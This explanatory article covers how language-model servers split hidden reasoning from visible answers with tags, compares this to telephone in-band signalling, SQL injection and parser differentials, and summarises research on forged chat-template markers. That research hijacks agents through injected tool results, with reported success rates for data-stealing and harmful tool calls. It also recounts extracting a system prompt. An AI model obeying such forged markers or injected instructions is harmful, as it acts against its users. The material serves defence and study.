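# Tag-Based Separation of Hidden Reasoning and Visible Answers in Language Models: How It Fails and How It Can Be Fixed

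## How a model's output is split into hidden reasoning and a visible answer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Many such models write the working and the answer in one stream of text, separated by a short marker called a tag, or delimiter. A second program uses the tag to find and remove the working before the reply reaches the screen. The hidden region is the text this program removes, and the visible answer is the text it passes on.

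In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview as a commercial product, hiding the model's reasoning and showing users a summary instead. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have since published the exact formats their models use to separate reasoning from answers. Most of what outsiders know about this separation comes from those formats and the software that handles them.

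### From the typed message to the displayed reply

NVIDIA's *Reasoning Parsing (Dynamo)* documents a system for running models on servers. In one example, a user asks Qwen3.5-4B, an Alibaba model, when a train that leaves at 4pm at 80 miles an hour will catch one that left at 3pm at 60. The user receives a single sentence saying that the second train catches up at 7pm.

The application first stores the question as a message with two fields, the text and a role that labels its source. Common roles are system (the operator's standing directions), user and assistant (the model). A chat template then joins the conversation's messages into a single sequence, with markers that show where each turn starts and whose it is. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company that hosts most open-weight models, explains that a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, even though the interface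 looks like a conversation. The template therefore usually ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, because without it the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. The markers differ even between models built from the same base, and a model performs far worse with the wrong ones.

A tokenizer splits the sequence into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and represents each one by a numeric ID. A token can be a word or a piece of one. Qwen's vocabulary has 151,646 tokens, according to its key concepts page, *核心概念*, and an English token covers about three or four characters. Nearly all tokens stand for ordinary text, but a few are control tokens, which mark structure, such as the start and end of a turn. Some models also reserve a token ID for the reasoning tag, while others write the tag in ordinary text tokens.

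The model now extends the sequence one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. For the trains, it writes that the first has a 60-mile head start, that the gap closes at 20 miles an hour and that this takes three hours. It then writes the closing tag and the sentence meant for the user. The model generates tokens the same way before and after the tag. In *What Is Reasoning*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) calls where reasoning tokens go "a learned convention". Training has taught the model to keep its scratch work before the closing tag, but no mechanism forces it to.

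The sequence then goes to the reasoning parser, a program that splits it into the hidden region and the visible answer. vLLM, a widely used open-source server, returns a response with separate fields for the reasoning and the content, according to its manual page *Reasoning Outputs*. The operator has to pick the right parser when starting the server because formats differ between models. vLLM's page lists eleven model series and nine parsers for them, and NVIDIA's page lists sixteen parser names.

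The opening tag may never appear in the output. The template for QwQ, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, puts the tag at the end of the prompt, so the model's output starts inside the reasoning. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) explains that Qwen3's template leaves the model to generate the tag unless the operator switches reasoning off. In that case, the template inserts an empty pair of tags, and the model continues as if it had already finished reasoning. A parser therefore has to account for what the template inserted. NVIDIA marks some of its parsers "force-reasoning", which means that they treat the output as reasoning from the first token until the closing tag.

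Streaming makes parsing harder. Most chat products send the output to the client (the user's app or web page) piece by piece while the model is still writing, so the parser has to assign each piece to a field before the rest arrives. vLLM therefore gives each parser two functions, one for complete output and one for streaming. The streaming function receives the newest piece along with the text and token IDs so far, and has to keep track of its position in the output. It cannot retract a piece of reasoning once that piece has been sent as content.

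Where the parser splits the output also determines which tool calls are run. A tool call is a passage of model output that a program runs as a command, such as a search or a file edit. NVIDIA's system separates the reasoning first and looks for tool calls in the rest, and vLLM likewise reads them only from the content field. This is sensible, since a model may consider a command in its reasoning and then decide against it. However, a misplaced tag can then change what the system does as well as what the user reads.

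Last, the client shows the answer field and leaves out the reasoning field. On a self-hosted server, reasoning is often "hidden" only in this sense. The server sends it to the client in a separate field, and the client's developer decides what to do with it. *Reasoning Parser*, from the manual of another open-source server, LightLLM, describes two settings. One separates the reasoning from the answer and is on by default, and the other controls whether the reasoning streams in real time. When the first setting is off, the reasoning and answer arrive merged in the content field.

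### What becomes of the reasoning in the next turn

A model keeps no memory between turns, so the template rebuilds the whole sequence when the user sends a second message. Someone has to decide whether the new sequence includes the earlier reasoning.

Reasoning from earlier turns usually does not stay in the conversation that the model sees. Qwen's rule is to keep the thinking block only in the final round, except in tasks where the model makes several tool calls in a row. To apply this rule, Qwen3's template searches backwards through the messages for the latest one written by a person, skipping tool results, which the format also puts under the user role. It keeps the reasoning after that message and removes any earlier reasoning. This saves tokens and keeps old reasoning out of new tasks, while letting the model see a plan it is still carrying out.

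OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models follow a similar rule, which drops old reasoning once the model has given a final answer. OpenAI's library drops the reasoning when the last assistant message is a final answer, but vLLM's developers found that it did not cover longer conversations in which the client sends back reasoning from several earlier turns. They added a function that finds the most recent final answer and drops all the reasoning before it.

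Other providers ask clients to send earlier reasoning back. An earlier version of DeepSeek's interface never carried old reasoning forward, and it rejected any request that contained it with error 400, the standard web code for a malformed request. Under the rules in DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, which covers the newer V4 models, the server ignores returned reasoning if there were no tool calls, but after a tool call the client must return the reasoning in full in every later turn or get the same error. A client that still follows the old rule will therefore fail once the model uses a tool. Xiaomi's *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products* sets the same requirement for its MiMo models and explains that missing reasoning leaves the model with an incomplete context. The documentation of the GLM models, *thinking mode*, goes further for coding work, where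 the model can retain its reasoning from previous turns. The stated benefits are continuity, better performance and lower cost, since the server can reuse more of what it has already processed.

### Three ways to mark the boundary

Think tags are the most common design. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5 all wrap their reasoning in opening and closing HTML-style "think" tags, and everything after the closing tag is the answer. Mistral's Magistral puts the word in square brackets, and one group of Kimi models uses unusual Unicode characters. IBM's Granite 3 models use plain English phrases instead of tags. "Here's my thought process:" opens the reasoning, and another phrase opens the response. Anyone might type those words in a normal conversation, so Granite is the clearest example of a boundary written in the same ordinary language as the text it separates.

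OpenAI's gpt-oss models use named channels to separate reasoning from answers. OpenAI describes the format, called harmony, in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and in a guide, *OpenAI Harmony Response Format*, both published on August 5, 2025. The model writes its output as a series of messages. Control tokens mark where each message starts and ends, and a header names its channel, which indicates who should see it. The analysis channel is for reasoning, commentary is for tool calls, and final is for the answer. The standard system message instructs the model to name a channel in every message.

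This gives the parser more information than a single tag does, but also more to parse correctly. LightLLM's manual describes the parsing as a "complex state machine", a program that has to remember which part of the format it is in. The channel alone also doesn't always determine whether text should be hidden. Before a series of tool calls, the model may write a preamble that tells the user what it is about to do. A passage of OpenAI's guide, which a developer quotes in *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, puts this preamble on the commentary channel and says that users should see it, so a client that shows only the final channel will lose it. OpenAI (2025) recommends that developers use its harmony library, which uses the same code to build the prompt and parse the output.

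In the third design, only the prompt tells the model to use the tags. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 had a feature called Artifacts, which put code and documents into a panel beside the chat. In September 2024 a developer got the model to recite its instructions piece by piece and described the result in njpearman, *The Claude Artifacts system prompt (or message)*. The instructions told the model to consider, in one sentence inside a tag named antThinking, whether a piece of content should be an artifact. The tag never appeared in the data sent to the browser, so njpearman concluded that Anthropic's server almost certainly removed it. The developer inferred this without seeing the server, and the text of the prompt is itself a reconstruction. If the inference is right, the separation depended on the model following the prompt's instruction to use the tag.

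### Why providers hide the reasoning

When OpenAI launched o1, it explained in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) why it hid the model's reasoning from users. The company wanted to monitor the reasoning, for example for signs that the model was manipulating a user. This required leaving the model free to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train the reasoning to comply with its policies. It did not want to show users text that lacked this training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, interpreted competitive advantage to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train models on the reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages.

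OpenAI could not hide gpt-oss's reasoning from the people who run the model, so it advised them on how to handle it. The model card says that OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the reasoning, which may therefore contain invented content and language that falls short of its safety policies. It advises developers to filter, moderate or summarise the reasoning before showing it to anyone. OpenAI's *gpt-oss 中如何处理原始思维链*, the Chinese version of its guide to handling raw reasoning, adds that the text may reveal things the developer did not mean to disclose, such as rules in the model's instructions. Ronacher gives a simpler reason not to show the raw reasoning, which is that it is long and confusing to read.

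How much a leak matters depends on why the reasoning is hidden. If the aim is to keep the screen tidy, a leak is a nuisance. If the reasoning contains confidential instructions, a leak discloses them. If the aim is to keep the reasoning from competitors, tags offer no protection, because any client can read the text inside them. Some providers therefore keep the reasoning on their own servers or release it only in encrypted form.

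### Three kinds of failure

The most familiar failure is that hidden text appears in the visible answer. In *Fixing LM Studio gpt-oss Model Outputting Mixed Reasoning Content*, Chiang describes switching a dictation program to gpt-oss-20b to tidy up punctuation. The model returned its deliberation about commas and question marks, followed by the corrected sentence. Structural markers can get through too. A developer's report on NVIDIA's forum describes gpt-oss-120b replies that had a control token in the visible text and no reasoning field. The problem also affects hosted models. *GPT-5 sometimes returns intermediate reasoning steps in final `output_text` blocks*, a developer's report, describes replies that occasionally began with a series of steps before the real answer. From outside, nobody can tell whether a parser let reasoning through or the model wrote its scratch work in the answer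 region, and the two faults need different repairs.

In other cases the software puts an answer or a command in the wrong field. If the closing tag is missing, a parser that depends on it may put the whole answer into the reasoning field, and the user sees an empty reply. A tool call that ends up in the reasoning field does not run, because the tool parser does not read that field. If reasoning is instead treated as part of the answer, the software can run a command that appeared in the reasoning only as an option. A milder case occurred in Claude's Artifacts when njpearman got the model to repeat the examples in its instructions. The web page apparently treated the quoted artifact tags as real ones and garbled the display.

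The service can also break. DeepSeek's error 400, for example, stops the conversation because the client handled the reasoning field wrongly, but it leaks no secret and misdirects no command. This kind of failure does the least harm to secrecy and is the most visible to the people who run the system.

### The input side and the output side

A user cannot defeat the separation just by typing the tags, because the program that strips reasoning reads only the model's output, and the user's tags are part of the prompt. A developer raised this concern on Hugging Face's forum, in *Prompt Injection concern with think tags*. The reply distinguished the input, which goes from the user to the model, from the output, which goes from the model through the operator's server to the user.

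The developer then asked what would happen if the server disarmed tags in the input and the user asked the model to restore them. The model's reply would contain real tags, but the stripper would remove them along with whatever they enclosed. This protects the reasoning, but the same stripper will also delete part of an honest reply that quotes a pair of tags. The forum's sample code deletes text between an opening and a closing tag, but according to LightLLM's manual, some variants of DeepSeek-R1 leave out the opening one. On such output the code would find no pair and remove nothing.

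A think tag typed by a user can still affect the model, which reads the whole sequence and may treat the tagged passage as something other than the user's words. The model's output also becomes input on the next turn, when the model reads its last reply along with the results of any tools it called.

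## In-band signalling and parser differentials in older systems

Tag-based separation has two weaknesses that engineers know from much older systems. The tags travel in the same stream as the text they divide, which is called in-band signalling. More than one program reads that stream, so there can also be a parser differential, where two programs disagree about the structure of the same message.

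The term "in-band signalling" comes from telephone engineering. The standard definition, in Electropedia's *in-band signalling* (1992), covers any method that sends signals over the same channel and in the same frequency band as the user's communication, while *out-band signalling* (1992) covers signals that share the channel but use a different band. Programmers now apply the in-band term to any stream that mixes commands with content. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, a 2016 paper on input-handling bugs by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, gives the usual definition of a parser differential, in which two or more components of a system fail to interpret input equivalently.

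In-band signalling can fail with only one receiver, even if it works as designed, while a parser differential requires at least two parsers, each of which may look acceptable on its own. *LangSec revisited* (Poll, 2018) makes a similar distinction. It classes parser differentials as flaws in how a program processes input, and the misuse of telephone tones as injection, where an attacker reaches a working function that was never meant for outsiders. Moving the signals to a separate channel fixes in-band signalling but not parser differentials, because two parsers can still interpret the same message differently.

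### Tones on the telephone line

*In-Band Single-Frequency Signaling* (Weaver and Newell, 1954) describes how the Bell System controlled long-distance calls in the United States. An idle line between two switching offices carried a steady tone. When the tone stopped, the equipment at the far end treated the line as in use, and when it came back, treated the call as over. Short bursts of tone could carry the dialled number. These signals used the voice path, so the system worked on any line good enough for speech, without extra bandwidth or wiring.

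The receiver therefore had to respond to the tone and ignore speech on the same line. Its main protection was "guard action", which compared the energy at the signalling frequency with the energy in the rest of the voice band, since speech usually spreads across many frequencies and a pure tone does not. Engineers had to compromise on the strength of the guard because noise also spreads across many frequencies, and too strong a guard would have made the receiver miss real signals.

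Some speech still triggered the receivers. In one series of observations on receivers tuned to 2,600 cycles per second, Weaver and Newell recorded 69 false signals and attributed 48 to speech, 10 to electrical disturbances in the circuit and two to whistling. At that frequency, over 90 per cent of the imitations they noted across many thousands of calls came from the long "e" in words like "feet". Callers occasionally produced the control signal by accident in ordinary conversation.

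Callers later imitated the signals deliberately. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recounts how people in the 1960s made free calls by playing a 2,600 Hz tone into a pay phone. One of them, John Draper, found that a toy whistle from a cereal box made the right sound. AT&T, Bell's parent company, could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but none of this removed the weakness, because callers could still send the sounds that controlled the switches.

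The lasting fix was to send the signals on a separate path. Ritchie and Menard (1978), in *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*, describe a system that began linking switching offices in May 1976 and sent signals over data links that did not carry customers' voices. They mention that the old tones were "susceptible to fraud", but they give equal space to slow connections, the small number of possible signals and the cost of equipment on every line. The change had to wait for electronic switches because the old method suited the existing electromechanical ones, in which Bell had invested heavily.

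Schneier describes signalling as being separated from voice between the phone and the switch, but Bell's new signalling links ran between switching offices. Callers still dialled over their voice lines. In-band dialling does little harm because callers are entitled to choose which number they call. In-band control becomes dangerous when the person who supplies the data has no right to give the commands.

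### Delimiters and queries

Digital systems have the same problem. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) reports a case in radio that closely resembles a think tag. Bluetooth, older forms of Wi-Fi and similar protocols mark the start of each unit of transmission, called a frame, with a fixed pattern. If noise damages the pattern, the receiver misses the real start and keeps listening. It may then find a matching pattern inside the frame's own content and accept what follows as a new frame. Someone who can influence the content can therefore inject a frame without owning a radio, though the same content is harmless when the real start pattern arrives intact.

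SQL injection is the best-known version in software. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases, and many websites used to build each command by joining their own text to whatever a visitor had typed. If the visitor's text contained the character that ends a value, the database could read the rest as part of the command. As Poll points out, the database is working correctly. It receives one string, and nothing in the string shows which parts came from the website and which from the visitor.

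Early defences tried to make dangerous characters harmless. The web language PHP had a setting called magic_quotes that put a backslash before certain characters in all incoming data. Poll explains that this could not work in general because file paths, web addresses and database queries each need different treatment, and when text arrives it is often unclear where it will end up. PHP's developers removed the setting in 2012. Other programmers filtered the input with regular expressions, a simple kind of pattern matching. Sassaman and colleagues note that regular expressions cannot fully check a language with nested structure, such as SQL.

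Parameterised queries dealt with the cause of SQL injection. The developer writes the command with placeholders and supplies the visitor's values separately. The database settles the command's structure before filling in the values, so it treats them as values whatever characters they contain. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), technical director David C explains this fix and dates the first descriptions of SQL injection to the 1990s and the peak of the attacks to around 2010. Websites now rarely have the flaw, but it took a decade of break-ins to push developers towards better defaults.

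### Two readers of one message

Parser differentials have often defeated programs meant to check input. Sassaman and colleagues trace the security research on them to a 1998 paper by Ptacek and Newsham on intrusion detection. A monitor checks network traffic for signs of attack, and the computer it protects reassembles the same traffic into a session. If the two reassemble it differently, an attacker can send traffic that the monitor classifies as harmless but that harms the computer.

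HTTP request smuggling exploits a disagreement between two servers about where a request ends. Many websites have a front-end server that forwards visitors' requests to a back-end server over a shared connection. An HTTP request can mark its end by giving its length in advance or by sending its body in chunks with a marker after the last one. If a request uses both methods and each server follows a different one, the back-end server treats the end of that request as the beginning of the next, which may be another visitor's.

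Sometimes two parsers disagree about what a file contains. A certificate authority vouches for the name of a website, and a browser later reads that name from the certificate. Momot and colleagues cite a 2009 study that demonstrated more than 20 differentials between certificate libraries. With some of them, an authority could approve an obscure name the applicant owned while the browser read the name of a valuable site, such as a bank. They also describe the Android Master Key bugs, in which one component verified the signature on an app package and another installed the package. The two interpreted the file differently, so a phone could verify one set of contents and install another. The eventual fix included using the same parser for both jobs.

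GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* (March 2025) shows the mechanism in more detail through a flaw in ruby-saml, a library that lets a website accept logins from another service. Under the SAML standard, the login service sends the website a statement that names the user. The statement travels through the user's browser, so it needs a signature to prevent tampering. The signature covers the statement only indirectly. The login service computes a hash of the statement (a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes), puts the hash in a separate block and signs that block. The website must check both that the statement matches the hash and that the signature matches the block.

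ruby-saml did both checks, but it used two parsers, REXML and Nokogiri, and mixed their results. It obtained the statement through Nokogiri and the hash through REXML. For the other check, it obtained the signed block through Nokogiri and the signature through REXML. An attacker could write a message in which the two parsers found different signature sections. The signature check then compared a genuine block with its genuine signature and passed. The hash check compared a forged statement with a hash that the attacker had computed for it, and passed as well. Nothing tied that hash to the signed block. With a single valid signature, which could come from an unprivileged user's login, the attacker could log in as anyone.

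Two researchers independently noticed the double parsing, and each found a different way to make the parsers disagree. The fixed version released in March 2025 still contained both parsers, because removing one would have broken software that relied on the library. GitHub concluded that the gap between the two checks mattered more than the number of parsers. If the library had taken the hash from the block it was verifying, it would have been safe in this case even with two parsers. A system can therefore tolerate some disagreement between parsers if it acts only on the exact data it has checked.

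### Input as a formal language

Language-theoretic security (LangSec), a school of computer security, attributes many such failures to how programs handle input. Sassaman and colleagues treat a program's valid inputs as a formal language, meaning a set of strings that a grammar can define. The code that accepts or rejects input is then a recogniser for that language. In most programs the recogniser is unplanned, and its checks are scattered through the code that processes the input, which Momot and colleagues call "shotgun parsing". When a late check fails, the program has already acted on part of a bad message.

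LangSec's remedy is to write the grammar down and have a dedicated parser check the whole input against it before the rest of the program acts. The parser rejects input that does not fit the grammar. The slogan on the movement's website, LANGSEC, is "Full Recognition Before Processing!" Momot and colleagues think a parser should not supply a missing end marker, or discard the illegal part of a message and keep the rest.

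This contradicts Postel's law, an old rule of internet engineering: "be liberal in what you accept from others". Sassaman and colleagues accept that tolerance helps different programs work together, but argue that it makes parsing less consistent. Tolerant parsers repair bad input in different ways, so two parsers that agree on every valid message can disagree on invalid ones. A reasoning parser follows Postel's law when it guesses where a missing closing tag should have been.

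LangSec also has a mathematical reason for keeping formats simple. Suppose two parsers implement grammars *G*₁ and *G*₂, and write *L*(*G*) for the set of strings that a grammar *G* allows. The parsers accept exactly the same inputs if *L*(*G*₁) = *L*(*G*₂). Whether anyone can check this depends on the class of grammar:

- Regular languages need only a fixed amount of memory to recognise. An algorithm can always decide whether two of them are equal.
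- Deterministic context-free languages allow nesting, such as brackets within brackets, but the parser never has to guess between alternatives. Equality is still decidable.
- For context-free languages in general, where a parser may have to consider several readings, no algorithm can decide equality in every case. The same holds for more complex classes.

Momot and colleagues therefore advise designers to stay within the deterministic context-free class. They admit that software developers could hardly run the equality test in practice, and recommend generating parsers automatically from the specification instead. Equality is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because two parsers can accept the same strings and still build different structures from them. In ruby-saml, both parsers accepted the forged message. Sassaman and colleagues describe finding differentials by comparing the structures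 two parsers build from a message, which is closer to what security requires. Using one parser everywhere makes this comparison unnecessary.

Momot and colleagues reviewed 47 security bugs reported in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, between January 2015 and June 2016. They estimated that a design following LangSec rules would have avoided 35 of them. They attributed 13 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to the processing of invalid input. Because they advocate LangSec and judged the bugs after the fact, their estimate probably leans in its favour. Even so, most of the bugs in this encryption library involved reading input, and few involved encryption.

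The approach has more trouble with input that is both valid and harmful. Poll observes that LangSec work has dealt mostly with parser bugs and less with injection. A database command altered by an attacker can still be valid SQL, so an SQL recogniser will accept it. Sassaman and colleagues recommend a narrower grammar covering only the commands a particular application needs. This works if the designer can specify legitimate input in advance, but nobody can write such a grammar for everything a person might reasonably say to a chatbot.

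### Does the history apply to language models?

Writers on AI security often reason from these older systems to language models. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Control signals and data share a channel.
2. Outsiders can write some of the data.
3. The reader cannot reliably tell the data from the control signals.
4. Therefore nobody can guarantee the boundary between them.

A tagged output puts control and data in one channel, since the tag and the reasoning are tokens in the same sequence. A reserved token is somewhat different because its own ID distinguishes it from ordinary text, much as an out-band telephone signal has its own frequencies on a shared line. Bell went further and took the signals off the line, but a model that only continues one sequence has no other place to write its tags.

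Outsiders can write much of the prompt, but they can affect the output only through the model's response to it, which makes an attack on the output less direct. The boundary is still unsafe because a delimiter can turn up in the wrong place without an attacker, as the long "e" did on Bell's lines. For example, a model can break the boundary by quoting a think tag in an honest reply.

The older systems differ most on whether the reader can tell data from control. Bell's receivers identified control signals by their sound, so a good enough imitation passed. A database that receives a parameterised query has a fixed rule for telling the command from the visitor's values, though both may still travel over the same connection. Parameterised queries thus removed the premise that the reader cannot tell data from control in SQL, which was enough to block the conclusion even though the other two premises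 largely still held. A shared channel is tolerable if the reader can identify control signals by a rule that the data cannot affect.

The reasoning parser is an ordinary program with fixed rules, so developers can repair it much as they repaired database access, by using an unambiguous delimiter, a strict grammar and the same parser in every component. But even a perfect parser cannot guarantee that the model wrote its reasoning before the closing tag.

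The other reader is the model itself, whose response to a tag comes from training rather than from a parsing rule that a developer could tighten. Schneier and David C write about this kind of reader in discussing prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The point applies equally to a tag in such text.

Schneier argues that language models have the same flaw as the old telephone network, which mixed data and commands. Developers can block each attack once they know about it, but they cannot block the whole class while the two remain mixed. He thinks the telephone company's solution, separating them, is unavailable because people want a model's behaviour to depend on the text it receives. He writes that models "self-modify based on their input data", which is imprecise, because a prompt changes what a deployed model writes but not its parameters.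 This does not affect his argument, which requires only that input text can influence behaviour. He expects piecemeal defences for now, but also expects a researcher to find a way to separate data and commands someday.

In December 2025, David C objected to the comparison with SQL injection because security professionals who saw that problem solved may expect an equivalent of the parameterised query and design their systems as if one existed. A database engine carries out instructions and stores data or uses it in queries, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. If a recruiter asks a model to assess a CV that contains a hidden sentence telling it to approve the candidate, the recruiter's request and the hidden sentence contribute to the prediction in the same way. Developers can train the model to give priority to real instructions, mark the data as data or try to detect attacks.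 David C sees these methods as imposing a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not contain one.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but David C thinks they cannot fully fix it in a language model and should instead limit the damage a confused model can do. For instance, a model should have no access to privileged tools while it processes emails from strangers.

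Schneier and David C agree about current models, but Schneier expects separation eventually, whereas David C sees a good chance that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries stopped SQL injection. Both argue from how these models work, and neither proves that a different design could not enforce the boundary.

A boundary that isn't guaranteed can also be good enough for a long time. Ritchie and Menard wrote that Bell's signalling methods had "worked well" for 25 years, while the network expanded enormously. Engineers could measure how often a vowel set off a receiver and adjust the equipment until the rate was acceptable. But they could infer little from that rate about a caller with a whistle, who could produce the false signal on every call.

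## Tags as ordinary text and tags as reserved tokens

A reserved token has its own ID, so in principle a model can tell a real tag from the same characters typed by a user. This works only if the tokenizer encodes the typed characters as ordinary tokens. It can also encode them as the reserved token's ID, and on many servers it does.

### One string, two encodings

Qwen3 reserves a token for the twelve-character marker that opens each turn of a conversation, but a tokenizer can also encode the marker as six ordinary tokens. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* to show that both encodings decode to the same text. The request, the served text and the audit log look identical, and only the token IDs that reach the model differ.

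A tokenizer normally searches the text for the strings of its reserved tokens, gives each match the reserved ID, and then splits everything else into ordinary tokens. Without that search, it would split the marker into ordinary tokens too. The tokenizer runs on the server, so the operator decides whether to include the search, and an attacker can control only the characters in the text.

If the server joins the whole prompt into one string before tokenizing it, a marker gets the same ID whether it came from the chat template, a user or a web page, because nothing in the string shows its source. To keep the template's markers distinct, the operator has to encode the untrusted text separately.

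Developers knew about this problem before anyone measured its effect. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, passed on AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's warning against tokenizers recognising special tokens in input text. Karpathy wrote that this leads to "footguns at best and LLM security vulnerabilities at worst" (a footgun is a feature that programmers can easily hurt themselves with) and compared the vulnerabilities to SQL injection.

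The comparison with SQL injection fits better here than it does for prompt injection in general. A tokenizer is an ordinary program, so it can use a fixed rule to keep typed markers separate from real ones, much as parameterised queries keep user input separate from database commands. But the rule only controls which token IDs the model receives, not how the model responds to them.

Hugging Face's Transformers library has had an option for this since August 2023, a year before Karpathy's warning. Willison demonstrated it on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The tokenizer encoded the marker for the assistant's turn as one ID by default and as six IDs with the option on. He thought the library's function for applying chat templates should handle the problem automatically, but wanted confirmation. vLLM 0.11.0 did not handle it when Zhan and colleagues put six chat and tool markers into user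 messages and tool results, and all six reached the model as reserved IDs.

### How much the reserved ID adds to an attack

Forged markers are most dangerous to agents, which are models that use tools and read text from outside sources such as web pages and emails. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) planted forged template markers in text that agents retrieved, to make the agents mistake where the text came from, an error called role confusion. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step agent tasks, the attack succeeded in an average of 79.76 per cent of cases across seven closed-source agents. The team also found more than 70 vulnerabilities in 942 commercial agents, which the vendors confirmed.

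A forged marker could mislead a model through its text, which looks like a turn boundary, or through its reserved ID. Deng and colleagues tried to separate the two effects on Qwen3-8B by splitting the markers into single characters, which removes the reserved IDs but leaves the text unchanged. Zhan and colleagues report that this lowered the probability of the model calling the attacker's tool only from 100.00 to 99.99 per cent. Deng and colleagues concluded that the attack relied on text that looked like a tag and did not need special tokens.

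Zhan and colleagues ran a larger test on models from four families: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B. They used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which each case combines a user's task with a simulated tool result that contains an attacker's instruction. The attack succeeds if the model's next output calls the attacker's tool. In "direct harm" cases that tool does something harmful, and in "data stealing" cases it sends out the user's data. They used 400 cases of each type and wrapped the attacker's instruction in each case in forged turn markers.

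For each case they prepared prompts with identical text and different token IDs. In the reserved version, the forged markers kept their reserved IDs. In the split version, the markers became ordinary tokens, as they would with the Hugging Face option on. Splitting also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, and a model might behave differently just because familiar text is tokenized in an unusual way. They therefore added a matched version, which kept the reserved IDs but broke up ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until it had as many tokens as the split version.

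The matched and split versions thus have the same text and the same number of tokens, and differ in whether the markers have reserved IDs. Zhan and colleagues call the difference in attack success rate (ASR) between them the identity gap:

Δ = ASR(matched) − ASR(split)

The table gives attack success rates in per cent and the gaps in percentage points. "Plain words" means the same instruction with role labels written as normal words instead of template markers. For GLM-4.5 on direct harm, for example, the gap is 71.1 − 11.1 = 60.0 points. Small mismatches come from rounding.

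| Attack | Model | Plain words | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | Qwen3-8B | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Direct harm | Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Direct harm | GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| Direct harm | Seed-OSS-36B | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Data stealing | Qwen3-8B | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
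| Data stealing | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| Data stealing | GLM-4.5 | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Data stealing | Seed-OSS-36B | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |

On Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS, removing the reserved IDs lowered attack success by 39 to 66 points. The matched version always stayed within 1.7 points of the reserved one, so the extra tokens explain almost none of the drop. On Llama and Seed-OSS, forged markers without their IDs were less effective than plain words. Identical prompts can give slightly different results between runs, so Zhan and colleagues repeated each test three to five times and accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run. All the gaps in the table passed except the one for Qwen3-8B on data stealing.

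Qwen3-8B behaved differently because it could recognise the forged turn from its text. With split markers, the attack still succeeded in 75.3 per cent of direct-harm cases, compared with 20.4 per cent with plain words. A small change to the markers' spelling lowered the attack's success rate by 39 points on this model and changed it by less than 10 points on the others.

The recognition seems to happen in the model's reasoning. When Zhan and colleagues switched reasoning off, success with split markers fell to 35.8 per cent, while success with reserved IDs rose slightly, widening the gap from 8.1 to 49.8 points. GLM-4.5 showed a similar pattern in relative terms. Without reasoning, it lost 60 to 99 per cent of the successes that did not depend on reserved IDs, but only 5 to 16 per cent of those that did.

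The 8-point figure is also less stable than those for the other families. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 18 points on direct harm. With two other forged blocks, the gap on Qwen3-8B was about zero for one and 19 points for the other, whereas on Llama it stayed between 55 and 62. Operators therefore cannot rely on one number to estimate how much the tokenizer option would help on a Qwen model.

### Where the ID gets its influence

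A model first turns each token ID into a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training. To test whether this vector explains the effect, Zhan and colleagues kept the reserved tokens and replaced only their vectors. On Llama, the attack succeeded in 98.2 per cent of cases with the original vectors, 96.1 per cent with the vector of a different reserved token, and 58.4 per cent with the average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary tokens. The model was apparently responding to a signal that its reserved tokens share, and the marker's exact ID hardly mattered.

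That signal probably comes from the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions. During this training, reserved markers appear only at real boundaries between turns, so the model can learn to treat them as proof that a new turn has begun. Zhan and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. When the markers had reserved IDs, all three tuned versions favoured the attacker's tool more, but none of the base models did. Two of the three pairs are Qwen models, so the evidence for other families comes from a single pair.

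This account also explains the role of reasoning. A model that receives the reserved vector acts on the forged turn directly, but one that receives ordinary tokens has to infer from the text that a turn has begun. Qwen3-8B often makes this inference in its reasoning.

### Why the earlier study found no effect

Deng and colleagues measured the probability of a particular tool call, while Zhan and colleagues counted how often the attack succeeded. On Qwen3-8B, the probability was already so close to 100 per cent that it could hardly reveal a difference between encodings.

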